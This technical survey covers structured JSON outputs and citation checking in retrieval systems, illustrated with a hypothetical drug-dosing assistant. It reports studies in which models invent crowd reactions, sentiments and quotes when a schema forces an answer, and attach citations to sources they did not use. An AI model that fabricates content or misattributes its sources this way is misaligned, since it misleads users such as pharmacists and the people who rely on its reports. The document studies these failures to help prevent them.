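The safest design lets the model finish reasoning before the schema applies. A developer can turn on the model's built-in thinking, which comes before the formatted output, or have one call answer in free text and another put the answer into the schema. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open models, the two-call method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, while thinking improved it in 43 and lowered it in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and can introduce errors, so in a dosing system, software should check that the dose and sources in the final object match the free-text answer.

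If a model must return its reasoning and answer in a single object, the reasoning field should come before the answer. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, then added a required reasoning field before the category.

| Model | Category only | Reasoning field first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 97.9% |
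| GPT-5.4, thinking off | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 81.7% | 99.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 98% to 100% without the reasoning field, so it could hardly raise their scores. Lin added this field and did not compare two orders of the same fields, so the gains show the value of reasoning before the answer. A rationale placed after the recommendation comes too late to give this benefit.

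A model may not write fields in the order the developer's schema lists them. Anthropic's service writes all required fields before any optional ones, so an optional rationale would follow a required recommendation even if the schema listed the rationale first. Google's Gemini service used to sort fields alphabetically, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* In another thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer found that Gemini filled in "primary_categories" before "reasoning", but wrote the reasoning first once its field was renamed "explanation". Alphabetical order would put "confidence" first in the orlavin schema, so the model would rate an answer it had not yet written. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (November 2025) announced that Gemini follows the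 schema's order more closely.

Developers can avoid these problems by making every field required and checking the order in real outputs. Claude may refuse to write step-by-step reasoning into a field, so developers should leave the detailed reasoning to the model's thinking.

The schema's field descriptions also influence the answer. When Lin put correct category definitions in the prompt and wrong ones in the schema, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 with thinking off fell from 100% to 73%, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 53% to 7%. A hospital that changes its definition of "insufficient_evidence" in the prompt therefore needs to change the schema's description too.

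### Comparing enforcement tools in RAG

Uğur and colleagues compared three enforcement tools inside a retrieval system, using Turkish legal documents. Outlines prepares a list of allowed tokens for each point in the format. XGrammar also keeps a stack, which lets it follow nested structures. LM Format Enforcer checks the format character by character. The table gives the rates of wrong document identifiers with zero, one or two worked examples in the prompt.

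| Model | Examples | Outlines | XGrammar | LM Format Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0.65% | 0.61% | 0.49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 0.32% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 3.20% | 3.08% | 3.06% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 0.24% | 0.53% | 0.33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | 0.48% | 0.31% | 0.06% |

No tool was best throughout, and the tools' speeds differed by less than 2% for each model. The differences in error rates were also small. The test with two examples contained 1,622 references, so the gap between 0.06% and 0.48% is probably about seven references. For Llama, the worked examples mattered far more than the tool.

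The study's accounts of its results conflict. In the paper's text, LM Format Enforcer has the lowest rates with one example, but in the table Outlines has lower ones. A blog post by Uğur and colleagues gives an error rate of 100% for Outlines without examples, but the table below that figure gives 0.65% and 3.20%. These results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a tool.

Uğur and colleagues also did not run the models without enforcement, so their study can't show whether enforcement raised or lowered the error rate. A developer can find out by running the same questions through the complete system with and without enforcement. Ray recommends separately counting valid outputs, right answers, usable right answers, and wrong but valid outputs, because a system that tracks only validity would have missed the errors in the calendar.

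## When a required field has no honest value: the PhantomFill experiment

The tests in the previous section used questions with right answers, so they don't show what a model writes in a required field when its input contains no answer. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen models such inputs and changed only the reply format.

### One question in three formats

The first set of inputs has 40 social media posts on subjects such as health, city policy and personal finance. One post shows 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of any reply. The models had to report how people were reacting. The second set has 20 customer support tickets, which give details such as the length of the call, its priority and the number of earlier contacts. Each ticket has only the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words.

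The models answered in three formats:

- Prose of two to four sentences
- JSON with escape values, where closed lists included "insufficient_evidence" and other fields accepted null
- JSON with required fields and no escape values: a sentiment from a closed list, a list with a minimum number of themes or complaints, and a representative quote

The inputs contain no replies and no transcript, so any concrete claim about what people said or felt counts as invented. A program scored the JSON by checking whether the fields held escape values. Usman used a language model to judge the prose and compared its judgments with those of a second model. The two models agreed 93% of the time, or 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparisons between the two JSON formats are therefore more reliable than comparisons between prose and JSON.

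The main experiment included the schema only in the prompt and did not use constrained decoding, so a model could still reply in prose.

### Results for thirteen models

The table shows how often each model invented a reaction in trials on the social media posts. Models are listed from lowest to highest rate when they had escape values. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except Opus's figures for the JSON formats, which come from 53 trials each.

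| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON, required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused every time) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
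| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose answers, in none of the 40 JSON answers when the schema had escape values, and in all 40 when it had none. In one trial without escape values, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The inputs and scoring were the same for both JSON formats, so the missing escape values are the likely cause. With 40 trials per format, the true rates could be as high as 9% with escape values and as low as 91% without them.

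No other model changed as much as GPT-5.5. The nine open models already invented a reaction in 91% of prose answers on average, so required fields could not raise that rate much. Haiku and Sonnet invented reactions less often with required fields than in prose. Usman's summary that "the form itself causes hallucination" therefore describes GPT-5.5 well, but most of the other models had the problem even without a schema.

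### Fields that leave no room for a caveat

On support tickets with required fields only, GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment in all 20 trials and invented complaints in 3. It never invented a quote and instead wrote in the quote field that none was available.

A model can write a disclaimer in a text field but not in a field that only accepts sentiments from a closed list. Usman puts lists with a minimum length in the same risky group as closed lists. The evidence for including them is weaker, because a model can also write a disclaimer in a list of text entries, and GPT-5.5 usually avoided inventing complaints on the tickets.

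For one ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts, the model reported that the customer was "frustrated". This is a reasonable guess that a support manager might also make, but nothing in the field marks it as a guess, so a dashboard would count it with sentiments taken from real conversations.

The recommendation would be the most dangerous field in the orlavin schema if it were a closed list of doses. A model could write in the rationale that no passage covers the patient's kidney function and still have to choose "500 mg every 12 hours for 7 days" as the recommendation. Software that passes only the recommendation to a prescribing system would drop the caveat.

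### Why escape values are not a general fix

Escape values worked for GPT-5.5 and almost always worked for Opus, but Sonnet used them in only 10% of trials. Eight of the nine open models still invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, did so in 60%, a lower rate than in its prose answers.

These models might have overlooked an option described in a long prompt. Usman therefore ran five of the open models under constrained decoding, with the escape value "insufficient_evidence" among the values the software allowed. The sentiment, theme and quote fields determined whether an answer counted as invented, and the models never used an escape value in any of them. The paper reports 203 trials in total, but its table lists 40 for each of the five models, which makes 200. When the schema had no escape values, the same models invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials.

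Two of the models did use "insufficient_evidence" 12 times in another field, the level of controversy. A typical output reported a positive sentiment, three themes and a made-up quote, then gave the controversy as unknown. Usman concludes that the models recognized the option but didn't use it where it would have meant giving up an answer. A simpler explanation, which the experiment doesn't rule out, is that controversy may be harder than sentiment to guess from like counts, so the models may have used the escape value only when no guess seemed likely.

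The experiment also doesn't show how often escape values lead models to withhold answers they could have given. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, but Usman reports this result only for the schema without escape values.

### An instruction not to guess

A developer might instead tell the model not to infer sentiment and to state when no reactions are available. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut invented reactions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model, which were four of the six models tested. Opus rarely invented anything with or without the instruction.

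Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by putting null in every field. The schema didn't permit null, so constrained decoding would have blocked this response. But it shows that Phi-4 could leave fields empty when told to, even though it never used an escape value in the three important fields when the schema merely allowed one. Combining a clear instruction with escape values might therefore work better than either alone, but Usman did not report testing this.

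This part of the experiment had only ten trials per model. If a model invented a reaction in all ten, its true rate could still be as low as 72%.

A team that had reduced invented answers with a prompt could lose that protection by switching to JSON output, and its tests of prose output would not reveal the loss.

### Refusals that break the software

On the social media posts with required fields, Haiku refused in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form honestly. Sonnet filled in the form 90% of the time. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Usman argues that this resistance comes from training and doesn't grow with model size, since the smallest and largest of the three resisted and the middle one didn't. Three models are too few to identify the cause, but the results show that a developer can't assume a larger model from the same company will behave better.

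Results also varied by subject. None of the Claude models invented anything about the support tickets in any format. Sonnet, which had described the mood of unseen crowds in 90% of trials, refused all 20 tickets. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat inventing a customer's words as more harmful than describing a crowd. The ticket schema also asked for a customer's exact words, which may have made the missing evidence more obvious. Developers therefore need to test a model separately on each kind of document.

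A prose refusal is honest, but a program expecting JSON treats it as an error. On the tickets, Opus returned a small JSON object of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A strict validator would still reject the object because it didn't match the requested schema, but software written to expect it could show the reason to a user.

The Claude models could refuse only because nothing enforced the schema. Under constrained decoding, Haiku could not have written its explanation in prose unless the service had treated the request as a safety matter. Usman did not test any commercial model with enforcement, so Haiku's rate of 0% may not hold when a developer enforces the schema.

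### How far the results apply

PhantomFill is the work of one independent researcher, and no replication appears to have been published. Usman has released the inputs, the scoring program and more than 4,500 model outputs, so repeating the test would be easy. The inputs are synthetic, written in English and limited to two subjects. They also come from templates, which makes them more alike than 40 real posts would be, so the stated ranges understate the true uncertainty.

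Usman reached the commercial models through the companies' command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. He argues that such instructions would make the measured effect smaller, but they could also make it larger, for example by telling the model to finish every task. They can't easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5's two JSON formats, because he tested both through the same tool.

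The models tested are no longer current, as Anthropic's documentation now lists Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. But newer models don't necessarily refuse more, as the results for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in *Search Engines Never Say No* show.

PhantomFill has no retrieval step, which is the most important limit on applying its results to retrieval systems. Its inputs plainly lack the evidence, and a program could detect the empty reply list before calling a model. A search over approved documents returns passages on the right subject, which make a guess look better supported. The rates could therefore be worse in a retrieval system, though PhantomFill can't establish this. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) comes closer by giving small models a passage and a JSON form with a field for the decision to "answer" or "abstain". As its title indicates, telling the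 models to abstain was not a reliable safeguard when the passage was misleading.

### Present, null and missing values

An empty field can mean several things, so a schema needs a clear way to represent each. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states. A field is present if it holds a value, null if the model explicitly left it empty, and missing if the output doesn't contain the field at all. Leaving out a field whose value is in the document is an omission, and supplying a value when the correct entry is null is a hallucination. A score that counts both as wrong doesn't distinguish a dose the system failed to find from one it made up.

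The weather example in Google Cloud's *Structured output* contains all three states. The model converts a written weekly forecast into JSON. Wind speed is a required field that accepts null, and humidity is optional. The text mentions neither for Wednesday, so the output has a null wind speed and no humidity field. For Sunday, the output has values for both.

Ferguson and colleagues also tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, including loan agreements, résumés and company filings. The number of valid outputs, out of 210, fell from 107 with the schema in the prompt to 77 with the vendors' enforcement switched on. The main new problem was that the services rejected complicated schemas. All three vendors refused the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs out of 42 without enforcement. On loan agreements, GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from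 86.9% to 70.0% with enforcement.

These schemas had up to 369 fields, so a five-field answer is unlikely to hit the same limits. But the service may stop accepting a large form if a developer adds an escape value to every field.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models produced valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right on text documents.

### What the vendors require

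OpenAI's documentation tells developers to mark every field as required. They can make a field effectively optional by allowing null as an alternative type. A valid output therefore never omits a field, and null has to represent every kind of absence. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests adding an instruction to return empty values or a set sentence for such inputs. The PhantomFill results suggest that the schema also needs to permit the value the model is told to return.

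Google Cloud makes fields optional by default and lets developers mark them as required. It warns that if the prompt doesn't provide enough context, the model will answer mainly from its training data, which a system restricted to vetted documents must prevent. It recommends letting fields accept null to reduce hallucinations.

Anthropic allows up to 24 optional fields per request and up to 16 fields with alternative types, including those that accept null. To simplify a large schema, it advises developers to make fields required and have the model supply a reasonable default. A default may be harmless for a page count, but no default is reasonable for a dose. The problem arises even in one of Anthropic's own examples, where the schema requires a customer name as text but the invoice in the prompt gives only a number, a date and a total.

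| Service | Required fields | How to permit an empty value | Restriction to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All | Add null to the field's types | The top level can't be a choice between two objects |
| Anthropic | Developer decides | Add null to the field's types or closed list | Enforced minimum list length can only be 0 or 1 |
| Google Cloud | Optional by default | Mark the field "nullable" | Closed lists can contain only text |

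A closed list of permitted values can rule out null even when the field's type allows it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the types for a temperature unit include null, but the only permitted values are "F" and "C". Under the general JSON Schema standard, null would then be invalid, because a value has to satisfy both rules. An explicit text value such as "insufficient_evidence" avoids this problem and works with all three services. It should contain no spaces, because Anthropic's service sometimes changes the capitalization of a word after a space, and software looking for the exact text could miss the refusal.

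Safety refusals need separate handling. OpenAI returns them in their own field, outside the developer's schema. Anthropic marks them with the stop reason "refusal" but still returns the status code for a successful request. Software that checks only for failed requests would treat the refusal as an answer.

### A bad schema and a corrected one

This schema for the orlavin answer looks strict, but it makes an honest refusal impossible:

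```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "rationale": {"type": "string"},
    "recommendation": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": [
        "500 mg every 12 hours for 7 days",
        "250 mg every 24 hours for 7 days",
        "do not use"
      ]
    },
    "confidence": {"type": "number"},
    "sources": {
      "type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1
    },
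    "would_change_answer": {
      "type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1
    }
  },
  "required": ["rationale", "recommendation", "confidence",
               "sources", "would_change_answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If no passage covers the patient, the model still has to choose one of three recommendations, state a confidence and cite a source, and constrained decoding would block any refusal.

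The corrected schema keeps the same five fields:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "rationale": {"type": "string"},
    "recommendation": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": [
        "insufficient_evidence",
        "conflicting_evidence",
        "500 mg every 12 hours for 7 days",
        "250 mg every 24 hours for 7 days",
        "do not use"
      ],
      "description": "Use insufficient_evidence unless the supplied passages give the dose for this patient."
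    },
    "confidence": {"type": ["number", "null"]},
    "sources": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
    "would_change_answer": {
      "type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}
    }
  },
  "required": ["rationale", "recommendation", "confidence",
               "sources", "would_change_answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The lists no longer have a minimum length, because a minimum in the schema would push the model to invent an entry. A recommended dose should still come with at least one source and one condition that would change it. Software can check for both after the model has finished, and the system can refuse if either is missing.

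The escape values come first in the list so that a model will refuse if it has been instructed to choose the first permitted value when it can't fill a field, a rule some developers use. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, prompts models to follow this rule for closed lists and to enter "#" in required text fields they can't fill. A program can recognize "#" as a placeholder, but it can't distinguish a dose chosen by default from a real recommendation.

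Separate values for insufficient and conflicting evidence give the reader more information than null does. *EviBench* (2026), a test with questions about products, uses a status field in its answers to distinguish the two, and an answer that reports a conflict must name the two sources that disagree. Refusals also include a figure for confidence that refusing was right. The orlavin schema sets confidence to null on refusals. Either convention works if the field's description defines it and the software handles the value accordingly.

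### A separate refusal object

The corrected schema still permits mixtures, such as a recommendation of "insufficient_evidence" with a confidence of 0.9. Software can reject these, or the developer can give refusals an object of their own. Google's Gemini documentation shows the technique with a spam filter, whose "decision" field holds one of two objects with different fields. In the orlavin case, a "result" field could hold either an answer, with a dose, a confidence figure and sources, or a refusal:

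```json
{
  "rationale": "No passage gives a dose for a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min.",
  "result": {
    "refusal": "insufficient_evidence",
    "would_change_answer": [
      "An approved passage with orlavin dosing for a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min"
    ]
  }
}
```

The rationale stays outside the choice so that it still comes first. Putting the choice inside a field also satisfies OpenAI's rule about the top level.

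This layout prevents a model from marking one field as unknown and inventing the others, which the open models in PhantomFill did. But Usman did not test it, and a model that ignores escape values may also ignore a refusal object. For such models, a developer has to rely on the separate check for sufficient evidence.

Developers can test a schema by asking questions the documents don't answer and recording what the model puts in each field. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which tests AI agents on planning changes to genomes, sorts the results for a required field into unsupported assertions, qualified estimates, abstentions, missing fields and outputs that software can't read. Under this scheme, "probably frustrated, judging by three earlier contacts" could count as a qualified estimate, while "frustrated" chosen from a closed list would be an unsupported assertion. The test should also include questions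 the documents do answer, because a schema that makes refusing easy may increase unnecessary refusals.

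## Whether the cited sources support the answer

A schema can require a source for every recommended dose, but a citation can satisfy that rule and still be useless to the reader. Judging whether a citation is sound takes four separate checks: whether the source exists, whether the search returned it for this question, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it to reach the claim.

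| Property | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up the identifier | The identifier belongs to a source about something else |
| The search returned it | Permit only the identifiers of retrieved passages | The model picks the wrong passage among them |
| It supports the claim | Match quotations word for word, then have a second model judge whether the source entails the claim | The quotation omits a condition, or the second model errs |
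| The model used it | Alter or remove the source and ask again | The answer stays the same because another passage supports it |

Matching a quotation to its source proves only that the words appear there. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also discusses whether a source is adequate for the user's situation. For example, a passage on adult doses can fully support a claim about adults but not help answer a question about a child's dose.

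### Real sources and wrong identifiers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone cited works that don't exist. Systems that retrieve their sources rarely make this error. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence and could not confirm that any was fabricated. The study didn't test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims.

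A real identifier can also belong to the wrong paper. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports a study in which Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 reviews on cardiology topics with web search switched on. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and found problems in 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the errors, 77% had a valid PubMed number that led to a different article, and only 0.6% were pure inventions.

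Yesil Science describes this as citing real papers for claims that don't appear in them, but a wrong citation number is a simpler fault. The intended paper may well support the claim, but a reader who follows the number won't find it. A system with vetted documents can avoid the mismatch by using software to fill in each title from its identifier. Shin and colleagues tested an automatic check on 270 references that experts had already judged. It found 60 of the 62 bad ones and, based on its reported specificity, wrongly flagged about three good ones.

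### SourceCheckup

To measure support for claims, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford built SourceCheckup, which they describe in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The program works in four steps:

1. It generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for physicians, and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
2. It collects a model's answer along with the sources the model gives.
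3. It splits the answer into single statements.
4. It has GPT-4 compare each statement with the sources. A statement counts as supported if at least one source in the same answer backs it.

Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and sources to validate the last step. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

The first results, from February 2024, cover five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models had no web search, and a significant share of the web addresses they gave were invalid. Gemini Pro performed worst, with sources that fully supported only about 10% of its answers. GPT-4 with web search did not invent addresses, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

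Wu and colleagues published a larger version in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), it covered seven models, and 50% to 90% of their responses were not fully supported. About 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported. All of these models are now obsolete.

The unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. If every answer had five statements and each independently lacked support 30% of the time, only 17% of answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but more than half of the answers from GPT-4 with search were. The type of question accounts for some of the clustering, since only 30% of the model's answers to the Reddit questions were fully supported.

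Some unsupported statements may still be true, but others contradicted their source. GPT-4 with search generated the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a study that had found no support for this assumption. In another case, a model's output gave 360 joules as the recommended starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less of it.

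Newer research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have a similar weakness. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), more than 94% of links from 12 of 14 models worked, and most led to relevant pages, but the pages might fail to support nearly half of the claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on open biomedical questions. Of 3,342 real citations from DeepSeek-V4, 41.2% supported the claim, 45.8% supported part of it and 13.1% were to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text.

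### Exact quotations that cover part of a claim

The closest recent counterpart to SourceCheckup for vetted documents is *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026). It tested fourteen models on 222 questions generated from particular subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models received the same retrieved sections and had to follow every claim with a section identifier and a short, exact quotation.

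Software then searched for each quotation in the section, allowing small differences in formatting. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. Finally, for claims with only partial support, it searched the retrieved sections for the missing evidence. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotations | Fully supported after a second search of the sections |
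|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Opus 5's quotations were almost perfectly accurate, but they fully supported only slightly more than a third of its claims and partially supported most of the rest. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation included the dose and the benefit but not the week.

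Longer claims were harder to support, and the Claude models wrote more of them. But Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also scored below GPT-5.4 on claims of similar length. The second search found the missing evidence for 316 of Opus 5's claims. The model had often used accurate information from the guideline but quoted too little of it, so the reader has to search the section for the rest.

SourceCheckup accepted support from anywhere in a source, so the 37.1% doesn't show that citations have become worse since then. The last column is a fairer comparison, and there the best models did much better than GPT-4 had. But their task was easier, because every question had an answer in the guidelines.

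Two of the researchers labeled 70 cases without knowing the automatic judge's verdicts. Their chance-corrected agreement with the judge was 0.86 and 0.81. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require quotations for every point, support improved for most models, but the gap between quoting and supporting remained.

### An exact quotation and a dangerous dose

Suppose a pharmacist asks for the orlavin dose for a man on dialysis whose creatinine clearance is 10 mL/min. The model recommends 250 mg every 24 hours and quotes ORL-15: "Creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min: 250 mg every 24 hours". The quotation is exact and covers his creatinine clearance, but it omits a later instruction in ORL-15: "Do not use in patients on dialysis."

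The identifier passes because the search returned ORL-15, and the quotation passes the word-for-word match. A second model that receives only the quotation would probably approve the dose too, while the whole passage would give it the sentence it needs to reject the answer. Removing ORL-15 and asking again would probably change the dose. This would correctly indicate that the model had used the passage, which is the right source, but not that the passage forbids the model's conclusion.

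A short quotation is useful for display, but the checking model should read the full passage and the question. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge only the quotations because they wanted to measure what a reader could verify on the spot. A judge that sees only a quotation can't detect an exception in the next sentence of the source.

Models that check citations also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight of them on a deliberately hard set of citations, of which 18.4% supported their claims. The models scored 0.649 to 0.750 on F1, which here combines the share of a model's approvals that were right with the share of supporting citations it approved. For example, a model would score 0.75 if it approved three-quarters of the supporting citations and a quarter of its approvals were wrong. The differences between models were within the margin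 of error, so paying for a larger checker may bring little benefit.

### Citations added after the answer

A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the source. The model may generate the answer from its training data and then attach a passage that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the source is among the retrieved documents, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

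The researchers looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They asked the question again to see whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase. The phrase alone gives no facts, so a model that cited documents for their content should have ignored it.

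| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| Random | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% |

Later work confirms the effect but finds it much smaller. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, planting four words from the model's answer in a passage the model had not cited. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, and for 2.9% to 14.8% on three others. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about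 Ledger was still in the prompt.

Part of the gap between 57% and 14.0% comes from which answers were counted. Wallat and colleagues left out the 30% to 37% of answers in which the original phrase didn't reappear. Including them would lower the 57% to roughly 36% to 40%. The rest of the gap may be due to differences in the model and the planted text.

Khan and Bhuyan also show how such a test can mislead. They planted words in passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the citation rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, because they had chosen passages the model cited. When they counted only citations for the planted claim, the planted words had an effect of 11 to 20 points.

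Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to help. Three search agents built from the same Qwen model, including Search-R1, moved their citations about as often as the original model did. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points.

These tests show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a source. They don't prove that the answer came first, since the Qwen model could have read Ledger's name in the right article and then given the wrong citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for what causes a citation. They ran the model with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run to the other, and measured how its tendency to open a citation changed. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal state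 at the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, at least in one small model answering simple questions.

A pharmacist who opens the cited passage, ORL-15, and finds the right dose may not care whether the model used that passage. But if the guide changes, a model that answers from memory could give last year's dose and cite this year's passage, and a reader who trusts the citation would not notice. In law, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) found in *Cited but Not Consulted* that replacing the named authority often left a model's verdict unchanged.

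A developer can test for this by changing the dose in a passage, or removing the passage, and asking again. If the answer stays the same and no other passage supports it, the model is probably relying on memory. Testing a sample of questions this way takes little compute, but testing every source in every live answer would require an extra model call per source.

### VeriCite: verify, select and rewrite

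Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, try to improve support by checking statements before the final answer is written. Their system uses a language model to write and a separate model, trained to judge whether one text entails another, to check:

1. **Draft and verify.** The language model answers from five passages with citations. The checker compares each statement with the passages it cites, and software deletes the statements that fail.
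2. **Select evidence.** The language model considers each passage separately. If it judges the passage useful, it answers from that passage alone. The checker tests these statements too, and software labels those that pass with the passage's number.
3. **Rewrite.** The language model combines the surviving statements, removes repetition and keeps their citations.

The researchers tested five open models on four sets of questions. The table compares VeriCite's average results over the four sets with those of a single prompt that asks for citations. Citation F1 combines the share of statements supported by their citations with the share of citations that are appropriate.

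| Model | Citation F1, single prompt | Citation F1, VeriCite | Correctness, single prompt | Correctness, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0 | 57.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 43.8 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.2 | 59.0 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.2 | 57.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |

Citations improved by 6 to 12 points, while correctness hardly changed on average. But on open-ended "how" and "why" questions, correctness fell by 1.4 to 2.2 points in every model. On questions that chain several facts, Llama's score fell from 12.2 to 8.4. Qian and colleagues suspect that the second step is poorly suited to such questions because they require combining passages. The orlavin answer also combines passages, taking the dose from ORL-15 and the duration from ORL-12.

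In a test with Llama on one question set, removing the checker lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but left correctness at 41.6. On 200 questions, citation F1 was 73.0 when Llama checked its own statements, 80.1 with the separate checker, which is about the same size as Llama, and 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model.

Some of the improvement may come from how citations are scored. Standard citation scores also rely on an entailment model, so a system that deletes whatever its own entailment model marks as unsupported is likely to score well. Human grading would be a better test.

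VeriCite needs up to 12 language model calls per question instead of one: a draft, five judgments of usefulness, up to five separate answers and a rewrite. It also doesn't check the rewritten text, although the model receives the original passages again and could add something new. A system for dosing questions should run the checker again on the final object and refuse if the recommendation fails. Deleting a statement can also be harmful. If the checker wrongly rejected the warning about dialysis, the answer would give the dose without the exception.

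### What readers do with citations

Physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said checking a model's references reassured them about its output. One Dutch doctor chose Perplexity because it gives sources. These are self-reports, so they can't show how often a busy doctor opens a source or reads far enough to find an exception.

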